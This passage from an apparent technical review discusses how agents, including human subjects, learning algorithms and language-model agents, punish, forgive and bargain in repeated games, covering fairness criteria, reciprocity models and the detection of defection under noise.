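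The researchers distinguish leniency, which means not retaliating for a first defection, from forgiveness, which means returning to cooperation after punishing. In the three noisy versions where cooperation could be an equilibrium, players cooperated 63–77% of the time immediately after their partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in similar games without noise. The difference in forgiveness was smaller. After cooperation had broken down, players returned to it in 18–33% of the following rounds with noise and 6–28% without.

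The most common cooperative strategies were tit-for-two-tats (which retaliates only after two defections in a row), a version of it that punishes for two rounds, and lenient forms of grim trigger. Waiting for a second defection makes sense at this error rate, because a partner who is trying to cooperate will defect twice in a row by accident only once in 64 pairs of rounds. But a partner can exploit tit-for-two-tats by alternating between defecting and cooperating. In the running example, that partner averages 4 and tit-for-two-tats averages 1.5.

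These results don't identify a single best rule. No strategy accounted for more than 30% of players in any version, and many people always defected even where this did badly. The right amount of punishment also varied with the payoffs. A single round was enough to sustain cooperation only when cooperating gave the partner four times what it took from the player.

Fudenberg and colleagues also had the players divide money with a stranger, to see whether generous people were the ones who cooperated. They concluded that leniency and forgiveness came mainly from strategic calculation rather than concern for the partner. A designer therefore can't infer from this forgiveness that people put a high weight on a defector's losses.

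### Language models after a defection

Researchers have begun to run similar tests on agents built from large language models. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had Gemini agents play a ten-round game between two firms. Each firm chooses a quantity x to produce and earns x × (15 − total quantity). At the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 5 and earns 25. If both produce 3.75 instead, each earns about 28.1.

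The agents started at a quantity of 5 and reached 3.75 by the fifth round through mutual concessions. The researchers then set the opponent's quantity to 5.625, the most profitable reply to 3.75. The agent retaliated by raising its quantity to 5. When the researchers cut the opponent's quantity to 2.5 as a concession, the agent returned to 3.75.

We can translate the agent's choices into weights. An agent with a weight of 1 would produce 3.75 when the opponent does the same. Against an opponent producing 5.625, a selfish agent would produce about 4.69, and an agent with a weight of −1/9 would produce 5. The agent's retaliation of 5 therefore looks slightly hostile, although it may only have gone back to the equilibrium quantity. Its return to 3.75 implies a weight of 1 again if it expected the opponent to return to 3.75 too.

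Yao and colleagues instead attribute the retaliation to a dislike of unequal quantities. In their model, this dislike grows when the opponent produces too much, fades with time and falls when the opponent makes a concession. The evidence for the model is limited to a single sequence of injected moves. A prompt they used in a related game told the agent to punish exploitation, so similar instructions may have produced the retaliation here.

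In a larger study, *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested whether apologies and compensation led to renewed cooperation. They told two copies of a model how the last round of a prisoner's dilemma had ended, let each decide whether to apologise, and then asked both for their next move. In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take over some of the other's penalty points. The table shows what happened after one agent had exploited the other.

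| Model | Victim cooperated after an apology alone (first experiment) | Offender offered compensation (second experiment) | Average compensation | Victim cooperated after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 66% | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 46% | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 76% | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 43% |
| **Mistral Large 3** | 21% | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 3% |

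These figures fit the idea that restitution restores cooperation for GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but not for Claude and Mistral. When Claude offered compensation, both agents cooperated in 3 of 14 cases, compared with 9 of 16 when it only apologised. Mistral always offered compensation, but then defected 40% of the time. The models chose when to apologise and compensate, so the study can't show that compensation caused the cooperation that followed.

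The compensation was also incomplete. The victim had 10 penalty points and the offender none, so a transfer of 5 would have made them equal. In two of the three versions of the game, mutual cooperation would have given each agent 2 points, and restoring the victim to that level would have taken a transfer of 8. The transfers had no effect on the agents' later payoffs, because the experiment ended after the next move.

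GPT-5.5 and Gemini were much more forgiving after mutual defection. They almost always apologised and then cooperated, without offering compensation. Mistral was less consistent. In the first experiment, when it had no information about earlier rounds, it apologised every time it had been exploited, and all 30 of these trials ended in mutual defection.

A longer memory may make forgiveness harder. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that expanding the recall of language-model agents erodes their intent to cooperate. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.99. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation in this game when the discount factor is at least 0.5, so the agents had good reason to keep cooperating.

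All these results may depend on details of the set-up. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for researchers to check this, and its case study repeats the same prisoner's dilemma with different descriptions of the agent, the game and past moves. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses a similar design with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In both studies, the program records a defection if it can't parse a model's reply after one retry, so a tit-for-tat opponent would punish the model for a formatting error.

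## Partners who are selfish or hold another idea of fairness

The usual rules for punishing and forgiving are designed for partners who want to cooperate on terms the agent accepts. Some partners care only about their own payoffs, and others want to be fair but disagree about what fairness requires. A selfish partner can be easier to deal with, because it will cooperate as soon as cooperating gives it a higher payoff. The agent has to make cooperation the better option for that partner without inviting exploitation.

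### Fairness-mediated team learning

McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, designed a learning rule for this purpose, which they call fairness-mediated team learning. At each step, the learner considers a small random change to its strategy and works out how the change would affect both players' average payoffs against the partner's current strategy. A selfish learner would adopt the change if its own payoff rose. The team learner adopts it either because it raises the players' total payoff or because it narrows the gap between them. It uses the total as its test with probability

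ω = exp(−(π₁ − π₂)²/2σ²),

where π₁ and π₂ are the players' current average payoffs and σ is the learner's tolerance for inequality. With σ at 0.1, the learner always tries to raise the total when the payoffs are equal. It does so 61% of the time when the gap is 0.1, and only 1% of the time when the gap is 0.3.

If the goal is to raise the total payoff, the weight w on the partner's payoff loss is 1. If the goal is to narrow the gap between the two payoffs, w is −1 when the learner is behind. When the learner is ahead, no value of w represents this goal, because the learner's own gains then count as bad.

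The researchers tested the rule in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. They ran 100,000 pairs with random starting strategies. Only about 6% of selfish pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and most ended in mutual defection. When a team learner replaced one of the selfish learners, most pairs ended in mutual cooperation. In further runs, both players began by always defecting. Selfish pairs never left mutual defection, but pairs with one team learner reliably did.

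The team learner escapes low payoffs because, whenever payoffs are equal, it can pursue a higher total. It begins to cooperate occasionally, which leaves it with less than its partner, and it then favours changes that narrow the gap. Its cooperation comes to depend on the partner's, until cooperating is the selfish partner's best reply.

A learner needs to pursue both the total payoff and equality. A learner that pursued only the total cooperated unconditionally, and its selfish partner exploited it, much as partners exploit agents that have guilt but not envy. A learner that pursued only equality ended up with equal but low payoffs. Even two team learners can get stuck in stag hunt, because neither can raise the total alone.

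McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules compete in a population where the more successful rule became more common. If partners had fewer than about 20 learning steps together, selfish learning won, because the team learner had no time to recover what it lost by cooperating first. With more than about 60 steps, team learning took over even when only one learner in a thousand used it at the start.

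This happened even though a selfish learner always earns at least as much as the team learner it is playing. A rare team learner meets mostly selfish learners and earns more with them than they earn with one another, so selfish learning is evolutionarily unstable. It can still survive in games where selfish pairs already reach the highest total payoff but divide it unequally, because selection in the model depends only on average payoffs. The researchers chose σ separately for each game to suit the team learner, although they report similar results with a single value of 0.25.

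### People facing an extortionate partner

McAvoy and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 60 students played sixty rounds of the running example, at ten cents a point. The students were not told that their opponents were computer programs, which used zero-determinant strategies. A strongly extortionate program's payoff exceeded 1 by three times as much as the student's did, while a strongly generous program's payoff fell short of 3 by three times as much as the student's did.

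A student who gave either program an extra point got a third of a point back, so students earned the most by always cooperating. With the generous program, always cooperating earned both sides 3 points a round. With the extortionate one, it earned the student about 1.9 and the program about 3.7, while always defecting earned both sides 1.

Students cooperated about 31% of the time in the first three rounds against both programs. By the last three rounds, they cooperated 85% of the time against the generous program but only 33% against the extortionate one. If students had been learning only to raise their own payoffs, cooperation should have increased by similar amounts against both. A student who understood the payoffs and still refused to help the extortionate program must have put a weight below −1/3 on the program's payoff.

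The students may also have been holding out for better terms, which would be sensible against a human opponent. The difference between treatments disappeared when people knew they were playing a program, but that result is consistent with both explanations. Only 28 students faced the two strong programs, and the difference was smaller and not statistically significant with milder versions.

### Enforcing equal payoffs

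An agent can also get a selfish partner to cooperate by tying the partner's payoff to its own. In the running example, the agent's payoff minus its partner's is 5 when only the agent defects, −5 when only the partner defects, and 0 otherwise. An agent that plays tit-for-tat falls 5 behind when its partner starts to defect, stays 5 behind while both defect, and catches up when the partner next cooperates. The total gap therefore never exceeds 5, so the average payoffs come out equal in a long game, and the partner can raise its own average only by raising the agent's too.

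In a Markov game, the agent may be unable to correct a gap this way, because the state may have changed. McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, prove that an agent can still enforce equal payoffs if it can find a policy and a function ψ such that, whatever the state s and the actions x and y,

gap(s, x, y) = ψ(s, x) − γE[ψ(s′, x′)] − (1 − γ)E[ψ(s₀, x₀)].

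Here x is the agent's action and y its partner's, s′ and x′ are the next state and the agent's next action, s₀ and x₀ are the first state and the agent's first action, and E is an average over chance. The function ψ can carry a correction forward over several rounds. Adding up the discounted gaps over the whole game cancels the ψ terms, so the average gap is zero whatever the partner does. The same method can enforce other linear relationships, including generous ones, if a suitable policy exists.

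The researchers' agent, called an enforcer, uses one neural network for its policy and another for ψ, and trains both to reduce the mismatch between the two sides of the equation. They trained it on the running example with γ at 0.99, against 100 random partners in succession. By the end, the enforcer had in effect learned tit-for-tat, since the payoffs that any partner could reach with it lay almost on a line from 1 each to 3 each.

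In a harder version, several rounds without payoffs followed each round of the dilemma. Payoffs rose on average when the enforcer played a selfish policy-gradient learner, but some pairs made little progress. Even in those pairs, the enforcer had made cooperation the learner's best policy, but the learner had failed to find it.

An enforcer does not try to raise the payoffs, so it needs a partner that tries to increase its own. Two tit-for-tat players that start by defecting, for example, each get a payoff of 1 in every round. Equal payoffs are also a reasonable standard only if the players are interchangeable, as the researchers acknowledge.

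### The Bayesian Reciprocator

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent that tries to work out what its partner values. Their Bayesian Reciprocator maximises

Rᵢ + BᵢⱼRⱼ,

where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are its own and its partner's payoffs, and Bᵢⱼ is the probability it assigns to the partner having the same utility function as itself. This belief is the weight w. It starts at 0.5, and the agent divides the other half equally among the other types it considers, such as selfish players and unconditional altruists.

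Suppose players take turns deciding whether to give up 1 so that the other gains 3, and one action in forty goes wrong. Giving requires a weight of at least 1/3, and the Reciprocator starts with a weight of 0.5, so it gives at first. If its partner then refuses to give, the weight falls to about 0.05 under Bayes' rule, because a selfish player is far more likely to refuse. If the partner has already given twice, the weight is about 0.67 and a refusal lowers it only to 0.66, because an accident is the more likely explanation. The Reciprocator therefore forgives a partner that has already given more readily than a new one, without a separate rule for forgiveness.

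The agent also has to recognise a justified refusal. A partner that refuses right after another player has refused it may be another Reciprocator responding to what looked like selfishness. To judge this, the agent tracks what any observer of the same events would believe about each player.

In simulated populations with selfish and altruistic agents, the Reciprocator became the most common type if each pair met at least three times. With nine meetings, it remained the most common until the error rate reached about 30%. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma against strategies such as tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and Pavlov, it also did best under nearly all the conditions tested. Cooperation among those other strategies broke down at error rates above 10%. Errors of perception did more damage. When agents never met twice and had to judge one another by watching, selfish players took over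 once observers misread 7.5% of actions.

The starting weight does not suit every game. In the running example, an agent with a weight of 0.5 would exploit a partner it was confident would cooperate. To avoid this, it would have to start with a weight above 2/3. The weight also never falls below zero, so the Reciprocator can withhold help but will not give anything up to punish a partner. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe it as a parochial cooperator, because it values only those it takes to be like itself.

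### Whether fair-minded agents survive

Selfish learners sometimes become reciprocal without a fair-minded partner. In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulated populations, all the agents first stopped forgiving defections, and what followed depended on how reciprocal they still were. The researchers proved a condition for recovery. If an opponent's degree of reciprocity is s, its contribution to a constant defector's incentive to become more reciprocal is proportional to

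(bs − c)(s + 1).

If these contributions sum to more than zero across the population, all the agents move towards tit-for-tat. With b = 1 and c = 0.5, an opponent close to tit-for-tat contributes about 1 and a constant defector contributes −0.5. A population of these two types therefore moves towards tit-for-tat if more than about a third of its members play it.

The proof assumes that forgiveness stays at its minimum, but in the full model, agents start to forgive again once they have all become reciprocal enough. A stricter condition guarantees convergence to constant defection without this assumption, but many populations meet neither condition. The population whose learning rates varied began forgiving before it met the condition for tit-for-tat, and it ended up at generous tit-for-tat anyway. Populations with varied rates also recovered in all 500 simulations in which the researchers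 disturbed their strategies after they had become cooperative, while populations with uniform rates never recovered.

Selection might also act on preferences themselves. In some economists' models, altruism is the only stable preference in games where each player's effort benefits the other. Everyone in these models can see an altruist's preferences, so they work as a commitment that draws a favourable response. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* shows that this result depends on leaving out agents that commit to a fixed action. An agent that always takes the action altruists take among themselves earns as much as they do, so selection no longer favours altruism itself. If working out a reply to each opponent reduces an agent's payoff even slightly, the only stable strategy in a single game is to take the selfish equilibrium action against every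 opponent.

The result changes when agents play several games, because an agent with fixed actions has to learn a separate action for each. In simulations with two games, agents guided by a single altruistic or spiteful preference took over if the penalty for each game-specific action was high enough. The model doesn't cover aversion to inequality, and it assumes that agents can see one another's preferences. It still suggests that a general fairness function is more useful to an agent that will face many kinds of games than to one built for a single game. The competition between selfish and team learning included no agents with fixed strategies, so it doesn't show that team learning would survive against them.

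### Safety from exploitation

An agent that cooperates first takes a risk, because it gives up the payoff it could guarantee itself by defecting, which is 1 in the running example. *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) calls a strategy ε-safe if its expected payoff is never more than ε below the guaranteed amount, whatever the partner does. If ε is zero, the agent can't cooperate first.

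The conflict between safety and cooperation matters less in long games, because the agent can risk what it has already gained. A round of mutual cooperation yields 2 more than the guarantee, enough to offset the losses from two later rounds of cooperating with a defector. An agent that risks a little at first can therefore cooperate more and more with a partner who reciprocates. The number of cautious rounds it needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

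Roman and colleagues trained neural agents on this principle and had them play 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. An agent that always defects in this game is guaranteed a total of at least 25.

| Agent | Total against a constant defector | Total against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe agent, nothing to stake at first** | 24.8 | 34.1 |
| **Safe agent, large initial stake** | 24.6 | 45.4 |
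| **Agent trained only to encourage cooperation** | 9.9 | 55.2 |

The initial stake added 11 points in self-play and lost only 0.2 against the defector, but the safe agents still fell well short of the 75 points available from full cooperation.

This definition of safety also uses a low baseline. In the running example, a safe agent could cooperate indefinitely with a partner that defects every third round, because its average of 2 would still be twice its guarantee. Roman and colleagues acknowledge that a partner could push their agent below its fair share. They add that players may prefer different ways of cooperating, with different payoffs, and that an agent would need to distinguish a partner with a different preference from an exploiter.

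### Four standards of fairness

In the running example, the main criteria for a fair bargain all select mutual cooperation. In less symmetric games, they select different outcomes. Suppose firms A and B share a machine that runs for 15 hours a week. Each hour is worth 1 to A and 2 to B, and A has no use for more than 10 hours. If they can't agree on a schedule, neither uses the machine and both get 0.

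| Criterion | What it selects | A's hours and gain | B's hours and gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | The largest total gain | 0 hours, gain 0 | 15 hours, gain 30 |
| **Kalai–Smorodinsky** | The best outcome that gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain | 6 hours, gain 6 | 9 hours, gain 18 |
| **Nash** | The largest product of the two gains | 7.5 hours, gain 7.5 | 7.5 hours, gain 15 |
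| **Egalitarian** | The largest possible gain for the side that gains less | 10 hours, gain 10 | 5 hours, gain 10 |

A's largest possible gain is 10 and B's is 30, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky criterion gives each of them 60% of its maximum. If A could use the machine for all 15 hours, this criterion would give it 7.5 hours. The Nash criterion gives A 7.5 hours with or without the limit, because the limit only rules out schedules that the criterion would not have selected.

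The utilitarian and egalitarian criteria require a common unit for the two firms' gains, while the other two give the same schedule whatever units each firm uses. The utilitarian schedule is also hard to enforce, because A gains nothing from it and so loses nothing if talks break down.

Suppose A is an egalitarian and B follows the Nash criterion. A believes it should have 10 hours and B believes it should have 7.5, so their claims total 17.5 hours on a machine that runs for 15. If B takes 7.5 hours, A loses 2.5 in payoff by its own standard, and if A takes 10 hours, B loses 5 by its own. Each firm can see the other as the one that defected.

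Turner's definition of defection doesn't settle the dispute, because a sum with equal weights already favours the utilitarian criterion. With B's preferred schedule as the baseline, A's extra hours benefit A but reduce the total gain, so A defects if both firms have equal weights. With A's preferred schedule as the baseline, B's extra hours raise the total, so B defects only if A's weight is more than twice B's.

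### Learning agents that disagree

This kind of disagreement can turn limited retaliation into permanent conflict. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat measures a partner's gains against a cooperative policy that the designer trains in advance. Suppose A uses this method with the egalitarian schedule. When B takes 7.5 hours instead of 5, A records a debit of 5 and refuses to share the machine the next week. A then cooperates again, B takes 7.5 hours again, and the cycle repeats. The machine stands idle every other week, so A averages 3.75 and B averages 7.5. If B treats the refusals as defections and retaliates too, the machine stays idle longer.

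The Bayesian Reciprocator has a related problem. A partner that refuses to cooperate on terms it considers unfair may look selfish, and the agent would then stop valuing that partner's payoff. The conflict could persist even though both sides are willing to be fair.

Researchers usually test cooperative learning algorithms on games with a single cooperative outcome that all the players can accept. In *Normative disagreement as a challenge for cooperative AI*, Stastny and colleagues (2021) argue that these algorithms fail in bargaining problems, where several efficient outcomes favour different players and the agents can follow different norms. They propose norm-adaptive policies, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. These policies increased cooperation in their experiments, but a trade-off remained between cooperating with many kinds of partners and resisting exploitation.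 For example, if A accepted any recognised standard of fairness, B could insist on the utilitarian one.

### Accepting less if the partner gets less too

Splitting the difference would give A 8.75 hours, but an agent that always does this gives its partners a reason to exaggerate what they consider fair. Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* suggests accepting an unfair bargain only if the partner also does worse than it would under the fair one.

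In the example, A can accept a gain below 10 as long as B's gain is also below 10. B can accept a gain below 15 as long as A's is below 7.5. They could agree that A uses the machine for 7 hours and B for 4.75, for gains of 7 and 9.5. The machine would stand idle for 3.25 hours, but both firms would do much better than with no agreement. Neither would profit from its own standard, since each would gain more by accepting the other's.

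Each agent would prepare a series of bargains that get steadily worse for both sides, starting with the one it considers fair. Yudkowsky's example begins with gains of 100 each, followed by 98 for the agent and 99 for its partner, and then 96 and 98. If the two series don't meet before the terms become too lopsided, the agents end up with no agreement.

A commenter on the essay proposed a less wasteful version in which each side gets what the other considers its fair share. A would use the machine for 7.5 hours and B for 5, leaving only 2.5 hours idle. A firm would gain nothing by exaggerating, because its standard affects only the other firm's payoff. Other commenters objected that a firm could also be hostile without losing anything. For example, B could decide, or threaten to decide, that A deserves only 3 hours. Under Yudkowsky's version, each step away from the fair bargain also lowers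 the payoff of the side that demanded it, so even a small deduction discourages such threats. One commenter concluded that agents that could fully inspect each other's decision procedures would need only tiny deductions, and so would end up close to the less wasteful version.

Both versions assume that each agent already has a standard of fairness that can compare the two sides' gains. An agent also has to consider its partner's alternatives. In Yudkowsky's example, a buyer accepts a smaller quantity at an unfairly low price. If the buyer can get the same deal from another seller, it ends up with the full quantity at the low price, and the deduction has no effect. Another commenter asked how the idea would extend to more than two players, where a bargain may be unfair to some of them and generous to others.

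### Rejecting unfair offers at random

Yudkowsky's principle also has a probabilistic form, for cases where an agent can only accept or reject an offer. Suppose a proposer offers to divide 100 points, both players get nothing if the responder refuses, and the responder considers 50 each fair. If the proposer keeps k points, where k is more than 50, the responder accepts with probability

p = 50/k.

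The proposer then averages pk = 50 whatever it demands, so it gains nothing by asking for more than half.

| Proposer keeps | Responder is offered | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Average points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50** | 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| **60** | 40 | 83% | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| **70** | 30 | 71% | 50 | 21.4 | 28.6 |
| **80** | 20 | 62.5% | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 |

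If the responder lowers each acceptance probability slightly, an unfair demand earns the proposer less on average than a fair one. For example, if the responder accepts 80% of the time when the proposer keeps 60 out of 100, the proposer averages 48, compared with 50 from an even split.

The same rule discourages a responder from exaggerating the share it deserves. If it claims to deserve 60, it should let the proposer average no more than 40. It would then accept an even split only 80% of the time, which would lower its own average from 50 to 40.

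Players who sincerely disagree about what is fair can lose many points. If both believe they deserve 60 of the 100 points, the proposer demands 60 and the responder accepts only two thirds of the time. The proposer averages 40 and the responder 26.7, and a third of the points are lost. Both still do better than if the responder refused every offer it considered unfair, which would leave them with nothing.

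The probabilities also depend on the proposer's alternatives. If a rejected proposer can get 20 points elsewhere, it averages 60p + 20(1 − p) by demanding 60. To keep this average at or below 50, the responder can accept at most 75% of the time. A responder that didn't account for the alternative and accepted 83% of the time would give the proposer an average of 53.3, making the unfair demand profitable.

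Another objection is that the responder has no selfish reason to carry out a refusal. Once the proposer offers 40, the responder gets 40 if it accepts and nothing if it refuses. To refuse, it must either commit itself in advance or put a weight below −2/3 on the proposer's payoff. Any fixed weight below −2/3 makes it refuse this offer every time, so a designer who wanted it to refuse with the right probability would have to draw the weight at random, as in generous tit-for-tat.

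A selfish proposer must also know or learn the responder's rule before it can respond to the incentive. Yudkowsky's original setting avoids this problem because the agents can read each other's source code. A proposer that learns by trial and error sees only whether the responder accepts each offer. Suppose the responder always accepts a demand for 50 and accepts a demand for 60 with 80% probability. Demanding 60 then earns 48 on average, but each attempt yields either 60 or nothing, so the proposer would need several hundred trials to be reasonably sure that demanding 50 earns more.

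## What changes when policies are neural networks

Fairness functions are easiest to define for finite games with pure strategies. A finite game has a fixed list of acts, so a designer can label each one as cooperation or defection. It also has a best and a worst payoff that a partner could have given, which set the scale of Rabin's kindness function. If the players may randomise, a finite game always has at least one equilibrium, as John Nash proved in 1950. A neural policy may randomise, spread a single defection over hundreds of small movements, and change during the game.

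### Expected and realised losses

When a partner randomises, its policy determines the agent's expected loss, but the agent experiences only the realised loss. The difference matters a great deal to an agent that is averse to inequality, but not to one with a fixed weight w, because the average of Lᵢ + wLⱼ is the average of Lᵢ plus w times the average of Lⱼ.

Suppose two agents can toss a fair coin in each round of the running example to decide which of them exploits the other. Each has an expected payoff of 2.5. If an agent applies Fehr and Schmidt's formula to the expected payoffs, it finds no inequality and values the toss at 2.5, above the 1 from mutual defection. If it applies the formula to the realised payoffs, with an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.6, winning the toss is worth 5 − 3 = 2 and losing it is worth −2.5. The average is −0.25, so this agent would prefer mutual defection. Economists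 call the first approach ex ante fairness and the second ex post fairness.

A reciprocal agent can judge a partner's action by its realised loss or its expected loss. Suppose the action gives the agent 6 or 0 with equal probability, and the status quo is 3. The expected loss relative to the status quo is zero, but an agent that punishes any realised loss will retaliate half the time, even though the partner did the same thing in every case. Judging by expected loss avoids punishing bad luck, but it requires the agent to know the odds, and the agent usually sees only the outcome.

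### Definitions that survive averaging

Payoff loss carries over easily to neural network policies, with the expected loss defined as the status quo payoff minus the expected payoff. Value influence, the Reciprocator's measure of harm, is already a difference between expected returns.

Turner's definition of defection also works with expected payoffs in place of payoffs, but it becomes very strict. Suppose the agent always cooperates and the status quo is that its partner defects in 5% of rounds. If the partner raises that rate to 10%, its expected payoff rises from 3.1 to 3.2 and the players' total falls from 5.95 to 5.9, so the change is a defection. A rise to 5.1% would also be a defection, so a designer would have to add a tolerance for small changes.

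Rabin's kindness function works for randomised policies in a finite game, because the expected payoff from a mixture always lies between the payoffs from the pure acts. A partner that cooperates 80% of the time gives a cooperator 2.4 on average, so its kindness is (2.4 − 1.5)/3 = 0.3. With neural policies, finding the best and worst payoffs means searching over every network the partner could use. A designer could train one network to help the agent and another to harm it, but training may miss the extremes. If the most harmful policy found in training leaves the agent with 1 instead of the true minimum of 0, the equitable payoff rises to 2 and the same partner's calculated kindness falls to 0.2.

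A weight that depends on chance events can't be replaced by its average. Suppose an agent's weight is 0.7 when its partner's loss is −2 and 0 when its partner's loss is 2, with the two cases equally common. The weighted loss averages −0.7, but the average weight times the average loss is zero. The rules of contrite tit-for-tat can't be applied to averages either, because they require judging every move. If a partner defects 10% of the time instead of 5%, no particular move can be singled out as the offence.

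### Telling a defector from an unlucky partner

Suppose accidents reverse 5% of an innocent partner's moves, and the agent suspects that its partner is defecting in 10% of rounds. A single defection is only twice as likely to come from the guilty partner, so the agent has to count defections over many rounds. If it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a guilty partner, the usual approximation for the number of rounds is

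n = [(1.645√(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842√(0.10 × 0.90))/(0.10 − 0.05)]² ≈ 150.

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% targets.

Over 150 rounds with a cooperating agent, the guilty partner defects about 7.5 more times than an innocent one, so it gains 15 points and the agent loses 22.5. The guilty partner has an 80% chance of being punished and an innocent one has a 5% chance, so guilt raises the chance by 75 percentage points. To deter the extra defections, the punishment must therefore lower the partner's payoff by more than 15/0.75 = 20 points, which takes about ten rounds of mutual defection.

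Larger differences are much easier to detect. If the partner defects half the time, the agent can treat two defections in five rounds as proof, with a false alarm rate of about 2% and an 81% chance of catching the partner. But distinguishing a 6% defection rate from 5% takes more than 3,000 rounds, so a patient partner can keep a small advantage for a very long time.

Real cases are harder than this calculation suggests. An agent that repeats the test after every round will have a false alarm rate above 5%. The partner's policy may also vary with the situation, in which case the agent needs separate counts for each situation. Some situations may never arise in cooperative play. For example, the agent would have to exploit a partner to find out how it responds to exploitation.

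### Labelling whole policies

In a Markov game, a single move such as turning left isn't labelled as cooperation or defection. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, argue that cooperation and defection are properties of policies, and usually matters of degree. They therefore choose a measure of behaviour and two cut-offs, and classify policies below the lower cut-off as cooperative and those above the higher one as defecting.

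One of their games was Gathering, in which two players collect apples worth 1 point each. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a while. Firing earns nothing directly, but the shooter can collect all the apples while the other player is gone. The researchers measured aggression by how often a player fired while both were in the game. Agents trained with scarce apples became much more aggressive than those trained with plentiful apples.

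The researchers then used the peaceful policies as cooperators and the aggressive ones as defectors. They had random pairs play and averaged the rewards to fill in a payoff table with the usual entries: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for exploiting a cooperator and S for being exploited.

The game is a social dilemma if R is greater than both P and S, 2R is greater than T + S, and players have a reason to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S), or both. Most of the social dilemmas found in Gathering had both, which makes them prisoner's dilemmas.

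In the other game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt prey and earn more if they are close together at the capture. Wolfpack also produced prisoner's dilemmas, along with stag hunts and games of chicken. Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone, but a payoff table doesn't include how hard a strategy is to learn.

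The result also complicates punishing defection. A wolf that hunts alone may be selfish or may not yet have learned to hunt with a partner. Its partner loses the same payoff either way, but in the second case punishment can help only if it makes joint hunting easier to learn.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, defection is easier to deter when agents are more patient, meaning they have a higher discount factor. But in both of these games, the more patient agents defected more readily. In Gathering, this is probably because an agent that removes a rival benefits only later, when there are more apples to collect.

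The cut-offs leave some policies without a label. If a policy counts as cooperative when it fires in less than 10% of steps and defecting when it fires in more than 30%, one that fires in 20% is neither. A policy's label can also depend on its partner. Tit-for-tat never defects against a constant cooperator and almost always defects against a constant defector, so it could get either label. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024) has the same problems because it uses the same kind of cut-offs.

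### Schelling diagrams

Schelling diagrams extend the payoff table to larger groups. They show what one player would earn by cooperating or defecting for each number ℓ of other players who cooperate (*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*, 2023). The two curves are R_c(ℓ + 1) and R_d(ℓ), where R_c(k) and R_d(k) are the average payoffs of a cooperator and a defector when k players cooperate in total.

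In the running example, ℓ can only be 0 or 1. The cooperation curve runs from 0 to 3 and the defection curve from 1 to 5. The gap between them is 1 at ℓ = 0, which measures fear, and 2 at ℓ = 1, which measures greed.

*OpenSocialJax* (2026) draws these diagrams for groups of five language-model agents. All five agents used the same model, GPT-6-Luna, and a line in the prompt assigned each one the role of cooperator or defector. The paper measured average rewards with each number of cooperators from none to five. In a version of Cleanup, agents had a reason to defect out of greed, since defecting against four cooperators earned more than cooperating with them, but not out of fear. A lone cooperator earned more than a defector in a group where everyone defected, because apples grow only if somebody cleans.

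In the running example, a selfish agent already retaliates by defecting. In a game with greed but no fear, retaliation lowers the agent's own payoff, so the agent needs either a negative weight on its partner's payoff or the prospect of later cooperation. Leibo and colleagues give a game of chicken with payoffs of 4 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for cooperating with a defector and 0 for mutual defection. An agent with weight w on its partner's payoff values cooperating with a defector at 1 + 4w and mutual defection at 0, so in a single round it prefers mutual defection only if w is below −1/4.

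A Schelling diagram shows how many players cooperate, but not which ones. This describes the game poorly if the players differ, so Demir and colleagues draw separate curves for the two players in their asymmetric dilemmas. The diagrams also don't show how players respond to one another. In *OpenSocialJax*, agents keep their roles for a whole episode, and the diagram compares the rewards from those roles. It can show a temptation to defect, but not whether a particular response would deter it.

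*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) uses the diagrams to check that Cleanup, Coins and two other games are social dilemmas before testing agents in them.

### Equilibria between networks

Nash's theorem applies to finite games, but a network's parameters can take a continuous range of values. *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks* (2025) states Irving Glicksberg's 1952 extension, which guarantees an equilibrium in mixed strategies if payoffs change continuously with the players' strategies and each player's set of strategies is compact. For network parameters, compact means that the set of allowed values is bounded and includes its boundary. *DUEL* (2026) applies Glicksberg's theorem to a competitive game between two networks, on the grounds that routine training techniques keep the parameters bounded.

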